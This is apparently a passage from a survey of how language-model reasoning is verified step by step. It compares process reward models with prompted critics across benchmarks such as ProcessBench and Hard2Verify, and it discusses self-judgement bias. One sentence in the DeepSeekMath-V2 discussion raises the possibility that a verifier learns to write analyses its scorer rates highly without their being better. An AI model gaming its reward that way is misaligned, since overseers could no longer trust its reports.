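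In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built PRM800K by having people mark the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. A positive step is correct and reasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is valid but unhelpful. The marks therefore mainly measure validity, but also partly reflect whether a step is sensible. To get more from each mark, the researchers favoured solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current process reward model (PRM), because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM replaced the annotators, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

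*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts, in which a model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step. A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do. Suppose six of eight rollouts from step 1 of the cosine solution reach 152, and one of eight from step 2 reaches it because the completer corrects the sign error. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.125, but both hard labels are 1.

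On 160 GSM8K steps that Wang and colleagues marked by hand, hard labels from four rollouts were right 86% of the time. More rollouts made the labels less accurate, probably because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a PRM trained on rollout labels estimates how likely the particular model that generated the rollouts is to finish correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels overrate steps when that model goes back and corrects mistakes.

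Labels from a prompted model are that model's judgements, so their quality depends on the model and on what it has to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label solutions to questions that require searching for documents. The researchers' own labels for 50 solutions agreed with QwQ's on 84% of steps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between QwQ's labels and a frontier model's was 0.82 on final answers but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The labellers had to decide whether a piece of reasoning gave "new useful information", which is vaguer than whether it was correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines prompted judgements with rollouts.

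### A thousand selected critiques

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, make the most direct case against relying on prompting alone. They prompted four open reasoning models to say whether solutions from the two olympiad sets in ProcessBench contained a mistake, and found several problems:

- Small changes to the wording of the prompt moved F1 by up to 3 to 4 points.
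- Many replies had no verdict in the required format.
- Some models solved the problem afresh when they should have been checking the solution.
- Others ran out of tokens or repeated themselves until the limit. Accurate critiques were usually under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

In one case, a 14-billion-parameter model was checking the value of an infinite fraction. It correctly found an error in step 6, then started working out the value itself. Its algebra gave √2, but its faulty numerical estimate gave 2.414, and it got stuck trying to reconcile them.

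To remedy this, the researchers fine-tuned the critic on examples of good critiques and called the result ThinkPRM. QwQ-32B-Preview generated critiques of PRM800K solutions, and the researchers kept those that followed the required format, were under 4,096 tokens and matched the human label for every step. Only about a fifth passed the format and agreement tests. The final set had 1,000 critiques covering about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning the largest model on them took four and a half hours on one GPU.

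The table gives F1 before and after training, and the share of unusable replies on OlympiadBench. F1 here measures only how well a model judges whether a solution contains a mistake, which is easier than finding the first mistake. Random guessing would score 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

| Critic | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
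| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

For the 14B model, finishing in the right format could account for more than half of the gain. Formatting can't explain QwQ's gain on OlympiadBench, where F1 rose by 22 points even though unusable replies nearly doubled. QwQ had also written the training critiques, so it improved by learning from a selection of its own better critiques. This supports the idea that general models have some of the skill but use it unreliably.

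The training critiques had to be selected for accuracy on individual steps. In a larger run with the 1.5B model, 65,000 critiques that matched the labels on every step produced a better verifier than 128,000 chosen only for a correct overall verdict. Math-Shepherd's rollout labels worked about as well as human labels, so the labels did not have to come from people.

ThinkPRM loses much of the compute advantage because it still generates a critique, and the critiques in its training set averaged about 1,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues also report that its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that after it labels a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject later correct steps.

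Newer general models probably make fewer formatting mistakes than these critics, but training still helped in a comparison on advanced proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended on how well the verifier's analysis agreed with experts' assessments. The verifier outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. It accepted a proof only if all eight separate checks passed, so some of the lead may come from the repeated checking.

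Training can also target the reasons a critic gives. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof verifier and a second model, trained on expert ratings, that scores the verifier's analyses. Adding those scores to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate. But the same kind of model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that such a model scores highly, even if they aren't better.

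### Training on a model's own judgements

Two recent methods train a verifier without human marks or known answers. Their training signal comes from the token probabilities or critiques that a training-free method would use directly.

The unsupervised PRM, or uPRM, of Gadetsky and colleagues starts from the first-error score, which adds up a frozen model's log-probabilities for "+" and "−". To make the score more reliable, they put about 13 solutions into one prompt, each marked with a proposed error position jₙ, and average the scores:

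S(j₁, …, j_N) = (1/N) Σₙ [log p⁻ₙ(jₙ) + Σ_{t<jₙ} log p⁺ₙ(t)].

Each probability depends on everything earlier in the prompt, so solutions that already have marks serve as examples for the next one. This can go wrong if every solution has the same mark. After a dozen solutions marked "no error", the model gives a high probability to another "no error", and the score is high whether or not the marks are right. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the marks are "no error" or "error in step 1".

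The verifier is a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a small number of added parameters. It proposes error positions, the frozen model scores them jointly, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. A bonus for spreading probability over several positions keeps the verifier from concentrating on one too early. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels.

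Once trained, uPRM scores each solution separately in a single pass. Its balanced F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench was 8 to 13 points higher than the frozen model's when both scored solutions one at a time. On the three harder parts, it came within 2.3 points of the results that Zhu and colleagues list for the same model when it writes several critiques and votes, but it was 11 points behind on GSM8K. On hard problems, training therefore provided most of the benefit of written critiques without the need to write them. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may still be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

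Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, get their labels from repeated prompting:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems.
2. Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times, giving a verdict on each step.
3. A majority vote decides each step's label.
4. The system picks at random one of the checks that agrees with the vote on every step.
5. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learns from about 63,000 such examples.

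The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The voted labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check. Voting raised the trained verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench from 63.9 to 67.5. Voting also worked better than showing the labelling model the correct answer, which led to an F1 of 66.4. When the model could see the answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached it and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

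The labels don't have to come from a stronger model. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also did the checking, the trained verifier still reached 65.1. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 52.2 for the same model when it voted over written critiques without training. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training added more than voting alone. Rahman and colleagues tested only mathematics and compared their verifiers only with critics that do not reason at length, such as GPT-4o.

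### Unfamiliar solutions and subjects

People who prefer training-free methods reply that a verifier becomes tuned to whichever model wrote its training solutions. A single model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues found that their rollout data trained a better verifier for solutions from LLaMA models than PRM800K did. They attribute this partly to the difference in style between PRM800K's solutions and those from LLaMA models, although their dataset was also four times as large. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that fixed training data also prepares a PRM poorly for new kinds of error. They train a second model to generate errors that the PRM misses, while training the PRM to detect them. This raised the accuracy of final answers by 3.4 points over the best earlier PRM, but it requires still more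 training.

A verifier can also become less useful as the model it checks improves. When Mistral-7B wrote 256 solutions per problem on MATH, choosing by the Math-Shepherd verifier's scores gave 37.3% correct answers, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Wang and colleagues then used the same kind of scores to train Mistral-7B further, which improved its solutions. After that, choosing by the verifier's scores gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. A developer who uses a prompted critic can move the prompt to a stronger model instead of collecting new labels.

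Zheng and colleagues found that the PRMs available in 2024 also adapted poorly to difficult problems, and were usually worse than prompted critics at locating errors. However, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which weighted voting with PRMs trained on easy problems beat majority voting on harder ones by 8–10%.

Using a verifier to guide a solution changes the solutions it has to judge. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a verifier trained on recorded demonstrations can therefore accept more wrong steps than one trained on the solutions its own verdicts lead to. In their example, the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and the generator then takes a route containing a hidden error that hardly ever appears in the recordings. Their remedy is to keep training the verifier as it interacts with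 the generator.

Trained verifiers also have trouble with new subjects, because most step labels come from mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested mathematical PRMs on college-level questions in 14 subjects. According to the survey, such a PRM carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) found a drop even in the sciences. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 of 55.5 in mathematics, 36.4 in physics and 22.8 in biology, where it accepted 86.1% of the correct solutions but located only 13.2% of the errors. Some of the drop may be because the biology errors are harder for any verifier to find.

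A trained verifier that writes out its reasoning may work better on subjects outside its training. Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM, trained only on mathematics, to choose among answers to doctoral-level physics questions and programming problems. It beat a PRM trained on all of PRM800K by 8% in physics and 4.5% in programming, though the physics set had only 86 questions.

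## Which verifiers find the wrong step

The most direct way to compare verifiers is to give them the same solutions and count how often each one identifies the step where human experts found the first error. Researchers have tested process reward models (PRMs) and prompted critics this way, and in one case token probabilities. The main benchmarks have not included tool-based checks, so those have no comparable scores.

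### Early results on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs and 19 prompted models in 2024. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined in until three agreed on the first error. The experts could consult a reference solution, while the verifiers saw only the problem and the solution to be checked. For a PRM, the researchers took the first step that it classed as wrong as its answer. These are some of the balanced F1 scores:

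| Verifier | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM, rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | critic | 10.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | critic | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critic, reasons at length | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
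| o1-mini | critic, reasons at length | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All of these models are now old. The best critics beat every PRM. The two 7B PRMs are 25 points apart, and their training labels are a likely reason. Rollout labels often mark wrong steps as correct on hard problems, where many flawed solutions still reach the right answer. The two PRMs also started from different base models, which may account for some of the gap.

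The PRM with human labels also beat a prompted Qwen2.5 model more than four times its size, which scored 49.3. A later PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 78.3, higher than every critic in the table except o1-mini. Developers of new PRMs still compare them with the 2024 critics. *GPRM* (2026), which describes a verifier that uses later steps to judge each step, lists GPT-4o's 61.9 as a baseline. Beating that figure doesn't show that a trained verifier is better than a current model with a prompt.

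The critics in the table also used different amounts of compute. The open models wrote eight critiques of each solution and took a majority vote, while GPT-4o and o1-mini wrote one. With a single critique, QwQ averaged 49.1, well below GPT-4o. On OlympiadBench, voting raised the share of errors it located from 37.8% to 61.4% and the share of correct solutions it accepted from 31.9% to 54.6%. One possible explanation is that many of its single critiques never reached a usable verdict. For single critiques, the researchers had the open models always choose the most probable token, which can trap a reasoning model in a loop.

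Voting made some weak critics worse. Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 14.1 with one critique to 5.1 with a majority vote over eight. The model wrongly rejected most correct solutions, and voting made it do so more consistently.

### One model used four ways

Comparisons between different models mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct allows a closer comparison, because two research groups tested it on ProcessBench in different ways. Gadetsky and colleagues read its probabilities for "+" and "−" after each step, and then trained a verifier, uPRM, from the same model without human labels. Zheng and colleagues had it write critiques. The table gives averages over the four problem sets:

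| Use of the model | First errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probabilities | 28 | 57 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | 39 | 66 | 48.4 |
| One written critique | 37 | 82 | 50.5 |
| Eight critiques, majority vote | 38 | 84 | 52.2 |

Writing one critique added 13 points to the score from verdict tokens, and writing seven more added less than two points, so most of the benefit came from working through the solution once.

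uPRM located the first error about as often as the eight critiques did, and on the three harder problem sets it did so slightly more often. Its lower score comes from false alarms. It accepted 89% of the correct solutions on GSM8K but only 48% on Omni-MATH, where solutions are longer. The rule for picking the first error, which penalises long solutions, may be partly responsible.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Gadetsky and colleagues' prompt presents one step at a time and forbids any explanation, while a critic receives the whole solution before it replies. A critique also takes far more compute than a single pass. The 13-point difference therefore reflects the prompt and the decision rule as well as the effect of writing a critique.

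This model can do better than all four figures, since it averaged 65.1 after Rahman and colleagues trained it on its own checks.

Training made a bigger difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised for solving mathematics problems. It averaged 19.9 as a prompted critic and 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K. The prompted version accepted nearly everything. On GSM8K it passed all the correct solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors, while the trained version passed 95.3% and located 53.1%. It seems that a model can solve problems well and still need training, or a better prompt, before it will reject a step.

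### Proofs by stronger models

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that made fairly obvious mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a verifier can't rely on knowing the final answer. Specialists in mathematics labelled all 1,860 steps, spending an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and the labels then went through three rounds of review. Only about a fifth of the solutions were correct throughout.

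Under the strict labelling rules, a step was wrong if it used a theorem whose conditions weren't met, or if it depended on an earlier mistake, even when its own algebra was right. Step 3 of the cosine solution would therefore be wrong as well as step 2.

On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored a balanced F1 of 69.7, followed by gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 60.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the trained verifier, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Prompted general models of about the same size did worse. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 16.4, down from 61.2 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0.

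Scores were higher when the task was to label every step, with GPT-5 reaching 85.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1. A verifier that puts the first error one step too late can still label most of the later steps correctly, because nearly all of those steps are wrong. For this reason, *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models check the work of tool-using agents, measures first-error accuracy separately.

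A low score can come from several kinds of mistake. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes accepting a flawed solution, rejecting it at the wrong step, and rejecting a correct solution. Pandit and colleagues' published rates make it possible to work out how often each one happened. In this table, the critics labelled every step, and the first step they marked as wrong counts as their answer. All values are percentages:

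| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed: right step named | Flawed: wrong step named | Flawed: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 68 | 26 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 51 | 39 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88 | 51 | 28 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 24 | 35 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 4 | 13 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 56 | 28 | 50 | 22 |

GPT-5 almost always detected that a flawed solution contained an error, but in about a quarter of cases it misidentified the incorrect step. Llama-3.3-70B failed because it accepted nearly everything, and Pandit and colleagues found the same tendency in other weak critics. The fewer incorrect steps these critics catch, the more correct steps they accept, approaching 100% for those that catch almost none.

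The trained model rejected most flawed solutions, but usually at the wrong step, and it also rejected 44% of the correct solutions. This is partly because false alarms add up over many steps, even though the model accepted 89.5% of the correct steps. Its percentages fit 18 correct solutions and 82 flawed ones, so Pandit and colleagues may have scored the PRMs on only half the set. The 44% would then be eight solutions.

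Many of the missed errors are gaps in an argument. On one olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but showed only that the equality held at a single point. On another problem, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a proof by cases. The critic, ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps. A calculation would not reveal such errors, so a critic has to notice what is missing.

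### Prompts, thinking time and votes

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 critics with two prompts, one asking for the first error directly and the other asking for a label on every step. Twelve critics scored higher when they labelled every step and 11 scored lower. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers suggest that labelling each step makes a model examine it more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the step. They advise trying both prompts with any given model.

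The models consistently did better when they reasoned for longer. On the task of labelling every step, raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

Pandit and colleagues took between 4 and 16 low-effort judgements from gpt-oss-20B and let the majority decide each step, but the score hardly changed. Their explanation is that checking a solution is sequential work, so several rushed readings cannot replace one careful one. A majority vote also misses an error that only one reading detects.

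Other ways of combining judgements keep those rare detections. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of gpt-oss-120B each list the defects in a solution, with the location and evidence for each. The lists then went either to a judge model, which checked and merged them, or to a moderated debate among the copies. An error that only one copy finds can therefore reach the final verdict, if the judge or the other copies accept the evidence. On *Hard2Verify*, the combined verdicts beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone, by up to 12 points. Most of the improvement came from catching more of the wrong steps.

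### Planted errors and other subjects

Human experts are expensive, so another approach is to introduce particular faults into correct solutions. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to do this with solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions. The faults include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular arguments and steps that are redundant but true. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged over 92% of the alterations correct.

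The score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.8, slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 68.2. GPT-4o scored 66.8, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a prompted model of the same size and family as the PRM, scored 57.4.

The overall scores are close, but the models differ by type of fault. On faults that make a step false or inconsistent, the PRM averaged 73.9, the highest of any model. On redundant steps it scored 50.4, no better than guessing, compared with 68.5 for Gemini. Training a PRM to recognise valid steps does little to make it flag a true statement that adds nothing, whereas one can ask a prompted critic to check for redundancy as well.

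Song and colleagues also found that many PRMs are strongly biased towards judging steps correct. ReasonEval-7B correctly classified 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o had the same bias, but less strongly, correctly classifying 82.9% of the correct steps and 58.2% of the wrong ones.

The mathematical PRMs did surprisingly well on further test sets built from science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.7 in biology and 71.4 in chemistry. The best prompted critics scored 54.5 and 51.8, but the only critics in those comparisons were open models, and the strongest critics from the main test were not included.

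These results conflict with *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, in which a smaller PRM from the same series did far worse in biology than in mathematics. On Song and colleagues' sets, that smaller PRM scored about the same in both subjects. The two studies use different measures, and planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Pandit and colleagues warn that errors inserted by a model may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A sentence rewritten by GPT-4o might also stand out from its surroundings, whatever the subject. The result shows that a mathematical PRM can detect some errors in biology, but it is weak evidence that the PRM would find the errors in a real solution.

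When a model acts as an agent, by running programs or using websites, a verifier can check the record of its steps in a similar way. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether verifiers can identify the step that was the decisive mistake in a failed run. GPT-5.5 identified the right step 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best method based on the structure of the run. In repeated tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scores ranged from 45% to 50%. These models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. A decisive mistake is also harder to define than a false line in a proof, since an agent can recover from an early error and fail because of a later one.

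### Scores from 2026

Wang and colleagues also tested newer models as single critics on *Hard2Verify*. The balanced F1 scores for labelling every step were 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.4 for the open model GLM-5.2. They left out ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning that models now produce. None of the 2026 studies described here gives a first-error score on either benchmark for a current frontier model.

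Google's new scores are below the 83.1 of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, more likely because of the prompt than because its models got worse. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects and counted a step as wrong only if a listed defect referred to it. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake are also wrong under the human labels, so a critic that reports only the original mistake loses credit for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the change. It scored 85.3 with the benchmark's original prompt, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8, so this test may no longer separate the best models.

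Rewriting a proof before checking it can help, and requires no training. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model divide a proof into small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final call filters out complaints that don't matter and matches the rest to steps of the original proof.

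One example is an olympiad proof with a lemma that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later argument treats the lemma as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma, but its members have opposite signs. Placing the lemma's exact conclusion next to the argument that cites it makes the error easier to notice, and the checker rejected the argument.

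Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini and ran each method eight times, counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it. On *Hard2Verify*, both the modular method and a direct prompt found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was clearer on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, where it found more of the known errors and reported fewer errors that matched none of them. Papers are longer than olympiad solutions, so a model given a direct prompt has more text to keep track of.

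*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits verification into two model calls. One searches a proof for possible errors, and the other decides whether a single proposed error is real and serious. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.68 at separating good from bad when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second task is easier because the model is told where to look, but the overall result still depends on whether the first call finds the error.

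A plain prompt can do fairly well at finding errors in research-level math proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports a small test in which a single check of the whole proof found the logical errors in eight of ten invalid proofs. The paper's step-by-step method is meant to deal with the kind of error that remained, where formal-sounding language hides a false argument.

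### Size, thinking time and training

Much of the difference between verifiers probably comes from the model's general ability and thinking time. Among the Qwen2.5 critics on ProcessBench, the average score rose from 32.6 at 7 billion parameters to 61.2 at 72 billion, though the 32-billion model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one. o1-mini scored 26 points more than GPT-4o, but they also differ in training. The gpt-oss results isolate thinking time better because they compare the same model at different effort settings. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B at high effort beat even the larger gpt-oss-120B at low effort by more than nine points.

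Training also helps when the model and the amount of thinking stay roughly the same, as it did for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models that researchers tested with and without training. At 72 billion parameters, the trained Qwen model beat the prompted general one by 17 points on ProcessBench and by 21 on Hard2Verify. None of these models reasons at length before answering.

GPT-5's lead of 32 points over the trained 72B PRM is poor evidence against training, because GPT-5 is a newer and stronger model and can reason through a proof before it answers, while the PRM only assigns scores. A fairer test would compare a current reasoning model with a copy trained to check steps, giving both the same number of tokens and the same new proofs. Khalifa and colleagues came close when they tested QwQ-32B-Preview before and after training, but they did not measure whether the model located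 the error correctly. This matters because GPT-5's results show that a verifier can recognise a flawed solution and still misidentify the step that contains the error.

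## Whether a model can judge its own reasoning

Many prompted critics check solutions that the same model wrote. If such a critic accepts step 2 of the cosine solution, which relies on the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), there are three possible explanations:

- **It lacks the knowledge.** The model has learned the false rule, so it would accept the step from anyone.
- **It favours its own output.** It would reject the step in another model's solution but accepts it here. This is *self-judgement bias*.
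- **It is lenient towards all text.** It would use the right formula if it had to do the step itself, but it approves almost anything it reads.

Two tests can distinguish these. In the first, the model redoes the step without seeing the original. In the second, the model sees the same error presented as someone else's work.

| Explanation | Doing the step afresh | Same error in another's work |
|---|---|---|
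| Lacks the knowledge | repeats the error | accepts it |
| Favours its own output | gets it right | rejects it |
| Lenient towards all text | gets it right | accepts it |

All three can affect the same model, so researchers have to compare rates over many errors.

### Early tests of self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their own answers without outside feedback, and the answers tended to get worse. Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately, and found that models were bad at finding errors but could often fix one when told where it was. Stechly and colleagues (2024) reported similar limits to self-checking in planning problems.

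These results suggested that finding errors was the weak point, but they could not show why models missed them. Telling a model where an error is also tells it that there is one, which would help both a model that is lenient towards all reasoning and one that is biased towards its own. To detect self-judgement bias, researchers also have to show the model errors it did not make.

### The same error in two places

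*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have made it. The input to a chat model marks which text came from the user and which came from the model. Tsui put the same wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure is not due to a lack of knowledge.

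The size of this "blind spot" is 1 − A_own/A_user, where A_own is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and A_user is the same share when the error is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length.

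The blind spot seems to occur because models rarely stop to reconsider. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui found that most examples in ordinary training sets for chat models contain no words like this, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot.

The experiment is a limited test of self-judgement because the models had not made the errors themselves and nobody asked them to check anything. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. A critic that receives a finished solution in a new prompt sees it as part of the user's message, so this blind spot should not affect the critic.

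Moving an error to the user's message helped much less when the model had made the error itself. Models then corrected only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had first left uncorrected. They must have had the knowledge to correct those, but their failure to correct the rest could be due to missing knowledge or leniency.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Comparing how well a model checks its own work with how well it checks other models' work can be misleading, because some models make subtler errors than others. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge one another's olympiad solutions as well as their own. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in GPT-5's or Claude's. Gemini's poorer results on its own solutions may therefore be due to errors that are harder to see, rather than to self-judgement bias.

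Some invented figures show how to allow for this. Suppose the two models catch these shares of the wrong steps:

| Checker | Gemini's errors | GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 85% |

Gemini catches 70% of its own errors and 80% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also finds Gemini's errors harder to catch, by the same 10 points: it catches 75% of them and 85% of its own. The difference between the two gaps is (70 − 80) − (75 − 85) = 0, so there is no sign of bias. If GPT-5 had caught 85% of both models' errors, the result would have been −10, and Gemini's difficulty with its own errors would need an explanation other than those errors being harder for both models to catch.

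The results for correct steps are better evidence that authorship matters. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept its own correct steps, though its rates varied less. A difference in difficulty cannot explain why each model did best on its own work. A model may find it easier to follow the kind of argument it would write itself, so the pattern need not be favouritism.

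Pandit and colleagues also found that the three models' accuracy in judging their own steps was usually higher than the share of those steps that were correct. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a model needs little skill at checking to get this result. If 60% of its steps are right and it approves every one, it judges 60% of them correctly, and catching even a few errors without raising false alarms would put it above 60%.

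### Separating the causes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made the same kind of comparison with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told who had written them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = checker's leniency + difficulty of the author's errors + own-error effect.

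The last term applies only when a model checks its own answer. It was positive for all six models and multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of the comparable wrong answers from other models would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Missing knowledge could produce this effect even if the models don't favour their own answers. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A model is likely to approve an error it would make again, and it is more likely to repeat its own errors than another model's. Leniency probably contributed too. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, and in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

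The models in that study had to find the error themselves. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) instead showed models a correction. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to use only capital letters. For each draft, an ordinary program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. The model that had written the draft and a model from another family then each decided whether to accept the edit.

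Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test, telling a model that a draft was its own also hardly affected its decisions. The main study could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points, and following formatting instructions is much simpler than checking a proof. Still, the results suggest that models don't resist changing their own text when they can see a valid correction.

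### Checking within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. The models judged whole solutions, some their own, some from the same model family and some from other families. To compare these settings, the researchers used *verifier gain*:

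gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

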